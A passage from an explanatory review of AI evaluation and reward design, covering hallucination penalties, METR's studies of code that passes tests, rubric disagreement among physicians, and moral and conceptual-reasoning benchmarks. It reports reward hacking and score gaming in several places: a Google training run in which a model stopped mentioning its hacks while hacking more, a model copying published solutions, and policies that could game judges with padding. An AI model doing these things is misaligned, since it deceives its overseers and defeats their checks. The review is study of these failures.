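- expected score for guessing = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*
- score for "I don't know" = 0

Guessing pays whenever *p* is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random. Now suppose that a wrong answer loses *c* points. The expected score for guessing becomes *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). To make guessing pay only above a chosen confidence *t*, set *c*/(1 + *c*) equal to *t* and solve for *c*:

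penalty = *t*/(1 − *t*)

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, which is a slip; its own formula gives 3.)

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, their best guesses would be right a quarter of the time. One model responds "I don't know" to those 40, and the other guesses.

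| Penalty for an error | Guessing pays above | Score of the model that abstains | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 70 |
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 75% | 60 | −20 |
| 9 | 90% | 60 | −200 |

With no penalty, the guesser ranks first despite making 30 false claims.

The same incentive operates within a group of answers during reinforcement learning. Suppose a policy answers a question 16 times, with one lucky correct guess, 11 wrong guesses and four replies of "I don't know". Under right-or-wrong scoring, Group Relative Policy Optimization gives the lucky guess a value of +3.9 and the other 15 answers −0.26 each, so training discourages admitting ignorance as much as being wrong. With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, the lucky guess gets +2.0, each "I don't know" gets +1.3, and each wrong guess gets −0.7. The policy then learns to abstain more often, though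 it still learns to repeat the lucky guess.

Rubrics can strengthen the incentive to guess. If a wrong answer still earns credit for being specific, as the invented dose did, the penalty must rise from *t*/(1 − *t*) to 1/(1 − *t*) times the credit to cancel that credit too.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a ten-point rubric. Even there, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. They argue that adding a separate test for hallucination would not help much, because developers would still compete on the tests that reward guessing.

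"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes changing the established benchmarks so that each question states the penalty for a wrong answer and the confidence threshold for answering. Some national exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties. The right amount of caution depends on the threshold. If it isn't stated, a model that abstains below 75% confidence will score lower than a bolder model when the penalty is light and higher when the penalty is heavy. If it is stated, the same model can adjust and do well in both cases.

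Kalai and colleagues show which behaviour scores best, but not how many of today's hallucinations result from scoring. They also prove that some hallucinations arise earlier, when a model first learns to imitate text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their formula also treats all mistakes as equally serious, although a wrong drug dose is plainly more serious than a wrong birthday.

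Open-ended answers fit the scheme less well. The simplest extension counts an answer as wrong if it contains any falsehood, but then a biography with one wrong date scores the same as one that is entirely invented. A model can also express doubt without abstaining, by hedging, leaving out a detail or asking a question. A doctor who writes "probably iron deficiency, but check the ferritin" has given a useful answer while being much less than 90% confident.

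*I-CALM* (2026) proposes incentives for models to abstain based on their confidence, and *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) looks inside language models to find out why they answer instead of abstaining.

### Passing the tests and finishing the work

Programmers write tests to check that code does what it should, and benchmarks reuse those tests to score code written by models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared this scoring with human review in its *Research Update* (2025). A program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average.

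The model's code passed all the developers' tests in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts, one per task, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not correctly do what the task required. The reviewers estimated that these four would take 26 minutes each to fix.

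The tests also did not detect copying. In several attempts, the model found the human solution online, since the projects are public. METR excluded those attempts, but automatic scoring would have counted them as successes.

The first study was small, and its reviewers did not maintain the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) addressed both weaknesses. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems that scores solutions by running tests. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 solutions by five models without knowing who had written them. The tests had passed 265 of those solutions.

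The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that their projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, about half of the solutions that passed the tests would still not have been merged. The models' test scores were on average 24 points higher than their adjusted approval rates, and 35 points higher than their unadjusted rates.

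Some rejections concerned style or a project's conventions, which matter more in code that people will maintain for years than in a script someone will use once. In other cases the code broke something else or failed to solve the problem. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after a review, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may have changed since then.

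Both studies compare ways of scoring, and neither trained a model on test results. METR suggests that training on test results would improve the qualities tests can check faster than those they can't, but the evidence is weak. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' approval, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best when released.

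Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, optimising these AI models for tests alone would lead them to neglect everything that tests miss. But the main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. Perhaps Anthropic also trained for quality, or perhaps clean code makes tests easier to pass. Comparing the two models is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### One reference answer for many good ones

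So far the narrow score has mostly given answers undeserved credit. A score based on one reference answer can also deny credit to a good answer that differs from it. In METR's second study, maintainers reviewed 31 solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. They found a valid solution among these for only one problem (3.7%). With so few problems, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 19%.

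Even that range may be too low for other benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, people removed tests that would reject valid solutions, even though tests check what a program does rather than how closely its text resembles a reference. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, the model judge rejected 16.2% of correct mathematical answers. Its task was easier than judging medical advice, because two correct answers to a mathematics problem must be equal.

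A rubric for an open-ended task can penalize good answers if its writer treats the reference answer's method as the only correct one. Gunjal and colleagues describe a rubric for sodium bicarbonate dosing that gives 5 points for applying one standard formula, so a doctor who chose a safe dose by another method would lose those points. Yuan and colleagues' rubrics avoid this by awarding points for what any valid proof must establish, but there may be no similar list of requirements for advice to a patient or an essay on free will.

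Denying credit to valid answers also makes a policy's answers more alike. Suppose a question has ten equally good answers and an untrained policy gives each one 10% of the time. Only the answer that matches the reference scores 1, and the others score 0. Under the form of training that Zhang and colleagues analyse, each answer's probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to e^(score/λ), where a smaller λ means stronger training. At λ = 0.5, the policy gives the reference answer 45% of the time. At λ = 0.2, it gives the reference answer 94% of the time and the other nine only 6% combined, although its answers are no better than before training.

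If the score treated all ten answers equally, this training would leave their probabilities unchanged, so it makes answers alike only if the score prefers some good answers to others. That preference can be tiny. If a judge scores one answer 0.05 higher than the rest, the policy gives that answer 58% of the time at λ = 0.02 and 94% at λ = 0.01. Group Relative Policy Optimization amplifies small preferences further because it divides by the spread of the scores.

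Similarity between different companies' models is harder to trace to scoring. Developers who train on the same reference answers, or with the same judge, would push their models towards the same replies. But the models also learn from much of the same text, and sometimes from each other's output, so they might give similar answers without any reward. In the comparison of more than 350 models mentioned earlier, the larger and more accurate ones tended to make the same mistakes. A shared answer key would not explain this unless the key itself were wrong, so the finding points to shared training text or to similar ways of learning from it.

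Successfully penalising false claims may also reduce the variety of a model's valid answers, even when the score treats every valid answer equally. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kalavasis and others, and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, showing that for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full variety of valid output.

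To measure the effect of scoring, researchers could ask several models the same open-ended questions before reward training. They would then train separate copies of each model with one reference answer per question, with several varied reference answers, and with a reward unrelated to content, such as one for correct formatting. If the models became more alike only with the single reference answer, scoring would be the cause. If they were already alike before training, scoring would explain only the increase in similarity.

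### Training on written reasoning

Scoring the process worked in mathematics and seems like a natural remedy for narrow definitions of correctness, but a training run at Google shows how it can fail. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In this run, the scorer had access to that reasoning, so training acted on it directly.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that produced none of Google's released models. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks not mentioned in the model's reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

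The fall in vocabulary greatly overstates any improvement. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone counting suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, even though it was growing.

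In a comparable run where the scoring excluded the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that training on the reasoning caused the fall in hack-related vocabulary. It does not show that this training caused the rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway as the model found more shortcuts. Google also analyzed an existing run rather than designing an experiment to test this, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models.

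The written text served a different purpose in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. The steps of a mathematical solution are part of the product, so an invalid step is itself a fault, and the policy can avoid the penalty only by writing a valid step or fooling the judge. In Google's run, the fault was in the solution, and the reasoning was evidence of it. The policy could make its reasoning look better by no longer mentioning the shortcut, while still earning any reward the shortcut had earned before.

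Even in mathematics, a good score for the written steps does not show how the model found the answer. A model that recalls the answer 73 from memory and then constructs a valid derivation of it deserves full marks under the rubric. The derivation is enough for a reader who wants a proof, but a developer still has to test the model on unfamiliar problems to learn whether it can solve them.

When a model explains a diagnosis, a judge can check whether the symptoms it cites appear in the patient's record and support the diagnosis. The judge cannot tell from the text whether the model used those symptoms to reach the diagnosis or picked them afterwards to support it. Rewarding accurate explanations is reasonable because patients and doctors read them. But penalising a model for admitting in its private reasoning that it guessed would mainly teach it to leave out the admission.

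### The case for narrow scores

One good reason checkable scores remain popular is that they take little work to produce. METR notes that tests are reusable, run quickly and need no human reviewer. Comparing a number with an answer key takes almost no compute, while training with rubrics can require millions of judgments from a language model.

Narrow definitions of correctness are also hard to dispute. In METR's second study, maintainers rejected almost a third of the human solutions that their own projects had already accepted, whereas a program that runs the tests will normally return the same result this year and next. Two laboratories can therefore compare their models without first agreeing on what good code looks like. An answer key is also unaffected by much of what misleads a judge, such as self-praise or a recent date attached to a solution.

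Training on such scores has also produced the large gains in mathematics and coding that Mahmoud and colleagues describe. The gains extend beyond the tests. Maintainers' approval of models' code rose over time along with test scores, though perhaps more slowly. METR still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models.

Some narrow scores can be fixed without losing these advantages. Kalai and colleagues' penalty requires only a new score for wrong answers and an extra sentence in the instructions, and the answer key stays the same. A mathematician who needs a sound proof can ask for it in a formal language, where a program checks every step and rejects unjustified ones without relying on a judge's opinion.

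For other tasks, the choice depends on how much the missing qualities matter and how much work it takes to add them afterwards. METR roughly estimates that the four solutions that passed the tests in its first study needed 26 minutes of repair each, about a third of the time the developers had spent on an average task. The tests therefore identified code worth finishing, even though they were a poor guide to whether it was finished. By contrast, a patient who is confidently given the wrong dose may have no chance to correct the error.

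## Scoring questions on which experts disagree

A rubric gives a clear reward only when people can agree on whether an answer meets its criteria. Physicians who marked the same answer against the same HealthBench criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. On conceptual questions, experts can also disagree about the conclusion. Two philosophers might agree that an essay on free will is clear and thorough while only one of them thinks it is right. Several research teams have therefore tried to score the reasoning but not the conclusion.

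### How much physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer marked against one criterion. About 94% of the cases were marked by exactly two physicians.

The physicians agreed in the other 77.5% of cases, but chance could account for much of that, because 77% of all verdicts were passes. Two markers who passed answers at random at that rate would agree 65% of the time (1 − 2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The physicians therefore got only a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Experts also disagree on tasks other than marking chatbots. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% agreement, and only 48% on borderline samples.

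To find out where the variation in verdicts came from, they divided it into three parts.

| Source | Share of variation | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are stricter than others |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Some criteria are harder to meet than others |
| Everything else | 81.8% | The particular answer and how a particular physician reads it |

The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and differences between answers, where one answer meets a criterion, another fails it, and every physician agrees about both. The 22.5% rate at which pairs of physicians disagree gives a rough way to separate the two. Disagreement at that rate produces a variance of 0.225/2, or about 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. On that basis, about 60 of the 82 points come from physicians reading the same case differently, and the other 22 from differences between answers.

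Finding better-calibrated physicians would hardly help, because differences in how strictly physicians mark explain little of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. They also found no detectable difference when physicians marked answers in their own specialty, but this test is weak because they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician marked.

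The clearest cause they found was missing information. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Markers disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the user had left something out or been ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty.

Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child but does not mention the child's weight. One physician might accept an answer that gives doses by age, and another might fail it for not asking about weight. But both can agree that when the evidence for a treatment is mixed, a good answer should tell the patient that it is.

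Even so, these labels account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of it remains unexplained. Some of the disagreement may arise because a physician might judge the same case differently at another time. No physician marked the same case twice, so the data can't test this, but in another study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who reread borderline biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

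### Turning two opinions into one verdict

A benchmark that records one verdict per criterion treats disputed cases like any others, which limits how well any judge can score. A judge that matched the physicians in every undisputed case would still disagree with a randomly chosen physician in half of the disputed ones, or about 11% of all cases. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore interpret GPT-4.1's modest score as HealthBench's judge (a macro-F1 of 0.709) mainly as a sign of disagreement among physicians. They may be right, but the limit on judges' scores does not show that GPT-4.1's mistakes fall on the disputed cases. They leave testing that for future work.

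If half of all physicians would accept the answer with doses by age, a judge that gives a single verdict in training still awards it either all 5 points for the criterion or none. The policy then learns one side's practice as firmly as it would learn something that every physician accepts. Awarding points in proportion to the share of physicians who accept the answer, here 2.5 points, would preserve the difference between disputed and universally accepted answers. With two markers per case, however, the only possible shares are none, half and all.

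Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping every physician's verdict and reporting results on disputed cases separately, so that readers can tell a mistake from a minority opinion. They also suggest filling the gaps in the test questions, since missing information was the one cause of disagreement that a benchmark's designers can remove. But real patients also leave out information, and a benchmark in which every parent states the child's weight would be easier to mark but would no longer test whether a model asks for it.

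The data covers 34 HealthBench criteria that apply to many conversations, so the rate for the other criteria could be higher or lower. The physicians were asked only whether an answer met a criterion, not whether the criterion was a good one. On moral questions, people can dispute both.

### Criteria for moral reasoning

*MOREBENCH* (2025) applies rubrics to moral dilemmas without scoring the choice a model makes. In some of its 1,000 scenarios, a person wants advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend cooked as a kindness. In others, the model must act, for example as an AI research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

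For each scenario, an expert in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning and gave each a weight from −3 to +3. A second expert then reviewed the list. This produced 23,018 criteria, which the experts sorted into five dimensions. The benchmark uses GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and mainly scores a model's thinking trace, the text it writes before its final answer. The table gives average results for 14 models from 2025.

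| Dimension | Share of criteria | Criteria satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the relevant considerations | 38.6% | 52.7% |
| Weighs them against each other logically | 24.2% | 47.9% |
| Helps the person choose what to do | 16.1% | 50.1% |
| Sets out its reasoning clearly | 13.1% | 53.6% |
| Avoids harmful or illegal advice | 7.9% | 81.1% |

(The paper's text gives 77.5% for harmlessness and 41.5% for logic, but the averages above match its results for individual models.)

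The researchers attribute the high score for harmlessness to companies' efforts to prevent harm. Some of the gap probably comes from the criteria. A model can avoid harmful advice by recommending very little, whereas a criterion about logic requires it to explain how two considerations affect each other. In one scenario about AI chess tutors, GPT-5-mini recognized that players who rely on the tutor might stop thinking for themselves and so do worse in their next tournament, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not.

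The team also tested whether the rubrics favour one side of a dilemma. For each of 30 cases, experts wrote a high-quality argument of about 500 words for one conclusion, and other experts argued for the alternative. The two groups averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance, whereas an answer key that accepted only one conclusion would have failed every essay on the other side. With only 30 essays on each side, the test could have missed a bias of several points, but it rules out a large one.

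A rubric that is neutral between two conclusions can still favor one view of what counts as good reasoning. The 53 experts decided what counted, and 83% of them came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. Two experts who marked the same responses agreed well on which criteria were met (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but this only measures agreement about applying an existing list. Finding out how much the lists depend on who wrote them would require several philosophers to write rubrics for the same scenario independently.

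A model could do well here by being exhaustive. The largest group of criteria rewards naming considerations, and positive criteria carry about 90% of the total weight, so a long trace that mentions every affected person and every principle has many chances to score. Consistent with this, a small or medium-sized model beat the largest one in all five model families. The team suggests that smaller models write out steps that larger ones take implicitly, which gives the judge more to credit.

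To correct for length, the team also reports the score per 1,000 characters, based on average trace length. On this measure, the largest model came first in four of the five families. But halving the length doubles the corrected score if the original score stays the same. A trace of 2,000 characters that scores 60 drops to 30, while one of 500 characters that scores 40 rises to 80. A policy trained on the corrected score would learn to drop any consideration whose share of the text exceeded its share of the original score, even if it mattered to the person asking.

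Scores on the benchmark were almost unrelated to scores in mathematics, coding and general reasoning, with correlations between −0.25 and 0.22. The team concludes that ability in those fields does not carry over to moral reasoning. But the correlations would also be low if the uncorrected score depends heavily on how much a model writes. In addition, 14 models are too few to detect a moderate relationship.

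### Reasonable verdicts

Rubrics of this kind are still unusual. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models between 2020 and 2025. Fifty-two compared the models' judgements with a reference answer, often the opinion of crowd workers. Only 28 checked whether a model judged similar cases alike, and 10 checked whether its verdicts were reasonable.

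They object to reference answers because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, and combining opinions doesn't produce a correct one. A majority can even contradict itself. Suppose three people agree that a doctor should break a patient's confidence only if the danger is serious and a warning would help.

| | Is the danger serious? | Would a warning help? | Should the doctor warn? |
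|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two conditions for a warning and a majority rejects the warning. A model trained to match the majority on all three questions would learn to give the same inconsistent answers.

Snoswell and colleagues propose asking of a model what people in a diverse society ask of each other. Drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, they describe a reasonable agent as one that:

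- reaches verdicts within an acceptable range;
- gives adequate reasons for them;
- treats morally similar situations alike;
- makes understandable mistakes when it makes any.

Giving full marks to several different answers avoids pushing a model towards one of them, but it is hard to say where the acceptable range ends. For example, some countries allow doctors to help terminally ill patients die, and others treat it as a crime. Someone has to decide whether both positions are reasonable, and experts who disagree about which one is right may well disagree about that too.

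A model could also stay within the range by never committing to a position. If it always recommends a compromise, it will rarely reach an unreasonable verdict and will look consistent from case to case. *MOREBENCH* reports similar behavior in Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which often surveyed the considerations and suggested a nuanced middle course without concrete steps. They satisfied only 32% and 39% of the helpfulness criteria, respectively. A test of reasonableness alone would probably have passed these answers.

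Snoswell and colleagues also hold that a reasonable agent would give good reasons for its verdicts, and that these would be the real grounds for the verdicts rather than "appealing verbiage" that merely resembles a human argument. None of the 69 papers tested whether the reasons a model gave were the ones that led to its verdict. Nearly all of them also presented scenarios in which the experimenter had already picked out the morally relevant facts, so the models never had to notice that a moral question had come up. The dilemmas in *MOREBENCH*, which average 195 words, have the same limitation, so its criteria for identifying considerations mostly test whether a model can expand on facts that someone has selected for it.

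Another way to allow for disagreement is to specify the moral theory in advance. A companion set to *MOREBENCH* has 150 scenarios in which a model must reason within one of five named theories. A marker then needs to know only what a follower of Kant, for example, would consider, which is far less contentious than whether Kant was right. Models averaged 65.9% on Kantian ethics and 64.8% on utilitarianism, compared with 58.0% on Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7% on contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements between self-interested people. *MOREBENCH* describes this as partiality towards the first two. The higher scores could also mean that those theories are easier to apply, or that their rubrics are easier to satisfy. All five theories come from Western philosophy, and the user still has to choose between them.

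### Rating arguments

Cooper and colleagues avoid scoring the conclusion in a different way, by asking how much one argument weakens another. Their dataset, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), contains short and long texts that each defend a position, along with critiques of those positions. By August 2026 it had grown to 560 positions and 1,461 critiques, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

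| Dimension | Meaning of a score of 1 |
|---|---|
| Centrality | The position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | The critique completely refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | Every statement in the critique is true |
| Clarity | A careful reader can pin down what the critique means |
| Dead weight | Nothing in the critique contributes to its argument (0 is best) |
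| Single issue | The critique makes only one independent point |
| Overall | The critique refutes the position and is otherwise of high quality |

Suppose someone argues that X and Y are independent, that each is 50% likely, and that either would make Z true, so Z is 75% likely. A critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about one third, because refuting X would lower the probability of Z from 75% to 50%. Multiplying centrality by strength gives the proportion of the argument that the critique refutes. Raters start from this product and adjust it for insight, clarity, errors and padding to get the overall score.

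One position in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers, following David Hume, consider impossible. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of her beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. A person can accept it and still think that Bertie has no such duty, just as a person who doesn't believe in ghosts can accept that someone else does. Three experts gave the critique a centrality of 1, since it targets something the argument depends on, but a strength of 0 to 0.1 and an overall score of 0 to 0.05.

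Another critique targets the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then whenever she believes that someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. That is a moral claim, so the argument does not start from facts alone. The same experts scored this critique between 0.95 and 1.

Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the first critique 0.9. It wrote that the premise describes a belief, but still concluded that the premise contains a hidden moral claim. A reader can recognise this error without deciding whether Hume was right, and the method depends on that. But the high marks for the second critique involve a philosophical judgement. The position's text classes the second premise as factual because it is about whether some beliefs are true, and a rater who accepted this would have given the critique a much lower score.

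### Whose ratings they are

Emery Cooper, one of the researchers, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, and other experts also rated some of them. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a model taking the benchmark rates the critiques, and its score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. For most critiques, the experts' average includes few ratings besides Cooper's, so the score largely measures how well a model predicts her ratings.

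As a check, four to six of her colleagues independently rated about 50 critiques, then discussed them for seven to eight hours. They had instructions to change a rating only for a reason, never just because others disagreed. Nearly all the large differences shrank to 0.3 or less. Most had come from differing interpretations of a text or views about how much detail a critique needs. Raters could also agree on the strength of a critique while disagreeing about its conclusion, which supports the idea behind the dataset.

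Three large disagreements remained, one of them over a critique of the position that a lack of money does not make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique is that if one person is born without legs and another has their legs removed at birth by the government, it seems odd to call only the second unfree to walk. The critique's four overall ratings were 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. How strong it seems depends on whether a reader shares that intuition, and readers who do are more likely to reject the position in the first place, so in such cases rating the argument is close to rating its conclusion.

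Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between raters that a model with the best possible judgement would score about 85. Higher scores would be hard to interpret, because a model might reach 90 by learning Cooper's habits, such as how harshly she treats vague wording, and the score would not distinguish this from better philosophy. The people who discussed the 50 critiques also worked on the same project and used the same written rubric. Philosophers from another tradition might agree with each other just as closely but give different ratings.

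In the 2025 version of the dataset, language models wrote about half of the critiques, and these were disproportionately weak, while long critiques by the researchers were almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues warn that a model could therefore perform well "in meaningless ways", by recognising the style of each group. The raters did not see who had written a critique, but Cooper and colleagues note that authorship was often obvious, so style may have influenced some of the ratings too.

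The benchmark tests how well models rate critiques. If a developer used its rubric to train models to write critiques, one of its rules would give them another way to game the score. Adding bad arguments to a good one lowers a critique's correctness but normally leaves its strength unchanged, and the guidelines suggest that a perfect refutation buried in errors and waffle might still deserve 0.5 overall. Suppose a model can generate ten objections, each with a 10% chance of being decisive. Submitting one scores 0.1 on average. Submitting all ten has a 65% chance of including a decisive one, so it scores about 0.33 on average, even though the reader has to work out which objection matters.

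### Consistency without an expert

A test of consistency needs no opinion about which arguments are good. ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) asks separate copies of a model for probabilities or preferences on related conceptual questions and checks whether the replies fit together. For any two claims A and B, the replies should satisfy

P(A) ≥ P(A and B),

because A is true in every situation in which A and B are both true. Let A be that a perfect computer simulation of a human brain would be conscious, and B that switching it off would be wrong. A model that gives A a probability of 40% and the combination 50% has made a mistake, whatever the truth about consciousness.

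Language models generated nearly 14,000 such constraints of 18 types, and an automated pipeline checked them. Cooper and colleagues then reviewed and approved 567, and only these count towards a model's published score. The reviewers' judgement affects the score through this selection. Whether one philosophical claim implies another is usually open to argument, so a reviewer has to exclude constraints that a reasonable person could reject.

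Failing the test is more informative than passing it. A model that answers 50% to every question satisfies the constraint above, since 50% is at least 50%. A model that is completely certain of every answer can also pass. It could label ten unrelated claims true or false in 1,024 ways, all of them consistent. If every claim has a true answer, 1,023 of these contain at least one error. Training on consistency alone could produce any of them and would not favor the correct one.

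A sensible model can also fail by chance. Suppose its replies average 60% for A and 58% for the combination, with a standard deviation of 5 points between copies. The combination will get the higher probability about 39% of the time, which counts as a failure unless the scoring allows a margin. Giving the same stock reply every time would avoid this, so the test can favour a model that does less reasoning about each question.

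### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Because the two benchmarks have different weaknesses, Cooper and colleagues combine them in their Conceptual Reasoning Index, which weights LMCA at 60%, ACCoRD at 20% and a third benchmark, DTBench, at 20%. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, the study of rational choice. They cover unusual situations that AI systems might face, such as dealing with a near-copy of oneself or with someone who can reliably predict one's behaviour. Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote most of the questions, and Cooper checked them all. The index leaves out a further 130 questions, which concern models' attitudes and have no right answer.

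On each part, 0 means random guessing and 100 is the highest possible score. The achievable ceiling is about 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two parts, so the best achievable index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100, or about 91. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and the team expected LMCA scores to start approaching their ceiling around August 2027.

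Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of DTBench questions correctly, so the benchmark is already close to its ceiling. A model at that level gets almost 20 points of its index score from questions with an answer key, the kind of task on which conventional training works well. The index therefore makes models look somewhat better at unsettled questions than LMCA and ACCoRD alone would.

Combining the parts makes the index harder to game. Replying 50% to everything would not help on LMCA, and recognising writing styles would not help on ACCoRD. But a model can still raise its total by exploiting one part, and LMCA offers the most to gain because it has a weight of 60%. The team hopes the index will encourage developers to improve models' conceptual reasoning so that the models can help with AI safety. However, williawa (2026) argues in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*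 that the same improvement would make misaligned systems more dangerous.

### Training a judge on expert ratings

Researchers can also use expert ratings to train a judge, which could then score far more arguments than the experts have time to read. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes such an experiment with Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model. The judge reads a position and a critique and gives one digit from 0 to 9 without writing out any reasoning. The rating is the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, so if 7 and 9 each have a probability of 50%, the rating is 8.

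Training moved these probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, which penalised small errors less than large ones. The researchers then measured how often the judge ranked two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, weighting each mistake by the difference between the experts' ratings. For example, reversing critiques rated 0.9 and 0.2 counts as 0.7, while reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 counts as 0.02.

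The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five different ways, and training improved the judge each time. On average, it closed about half of the gap between the original model and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In one split, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 with the standard amount of training and to 0.053 with four times as many passes over the data. The longer run used only 262 critiques, too few to teach philosophy from scratch, so the original model must already have had much of the ability it needed.

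Most of the improvement came from weak critiques. One test set included 100 that the expert had rated at 0.1 or below.

| Worthless critiques | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or above before training | Scored 0.9 or above after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by a person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Before training, the judge was about three times as likely to give top marks to a worthless critique if a model had written it. Fluent, confident prose may have raised its scores. But the dataset's builders also used judge models to select many of the model-written critiques, and some entered the dataset because judges had overrated them. The 29% rate for worthless model-written critiques is therefore higher than it would be for an ordinary sample of bad model-written arguments.

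The two zeros are less conclusive than they look. The table would not show a worthless critique that scored 0.8 after training, and a judge that had stopped giving high marks to anything would produce the same zeros. Harsher scoring alone is unlikely to explain them, though, because the ranking error was also lower, and a judge cannot improve its ranking just by being harsher.

To check whether the judge had only learned to recognise the style of weak critiques, the researchers had the test critiques reworded, and the improvement persisted. It was less reliable when they translated the critiques into Mandarin. There, the trained judge did worse than the original on two of the five test sets, although the judge from the longer training run did almost as well as in English. A judge that relied on particular phrases would have failed these tests, but one that relied on length or on how specific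 a critique sounds could still pass, because rewording and translation largely preserve those features.

Training also fixes the standard at the time of the ratings, and experts' standards can change. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) reports on a three-year study in which 16 philosophers repeatedly assessed philosophical writing without knowing who or what had produced it. As they came to recognise the formal competence of AI systems, they narrowed what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have changed their criteria to keep AI writing from qualifying, or they may have learned to notice an emptiness in writing that had at first impressed them. In the second case, a judge trained on their early ratings would keep rewarding empty writing.

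So far, the researchers have only tested their judge on existing critiques. The next step would be to train a policy to write critiques that the judge rates highly, and they expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. A training run as large as Gunjal and colleagues' produces 320,000 answers, more than a thousand for every critique in the judge's longer training run. Some of those answers are likely to contain whatever mixture of length, structure and apparent precision the judge wrongly scores as a refutation. Experts could check for this by rating the policy's critiques themselves. Rating a short critique takes 5 to 15 minutes, so rating 300 would take 25 to 75 hours, and the experts would have to repeat the check as the policy changed.

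## How tests come to define good reasoning

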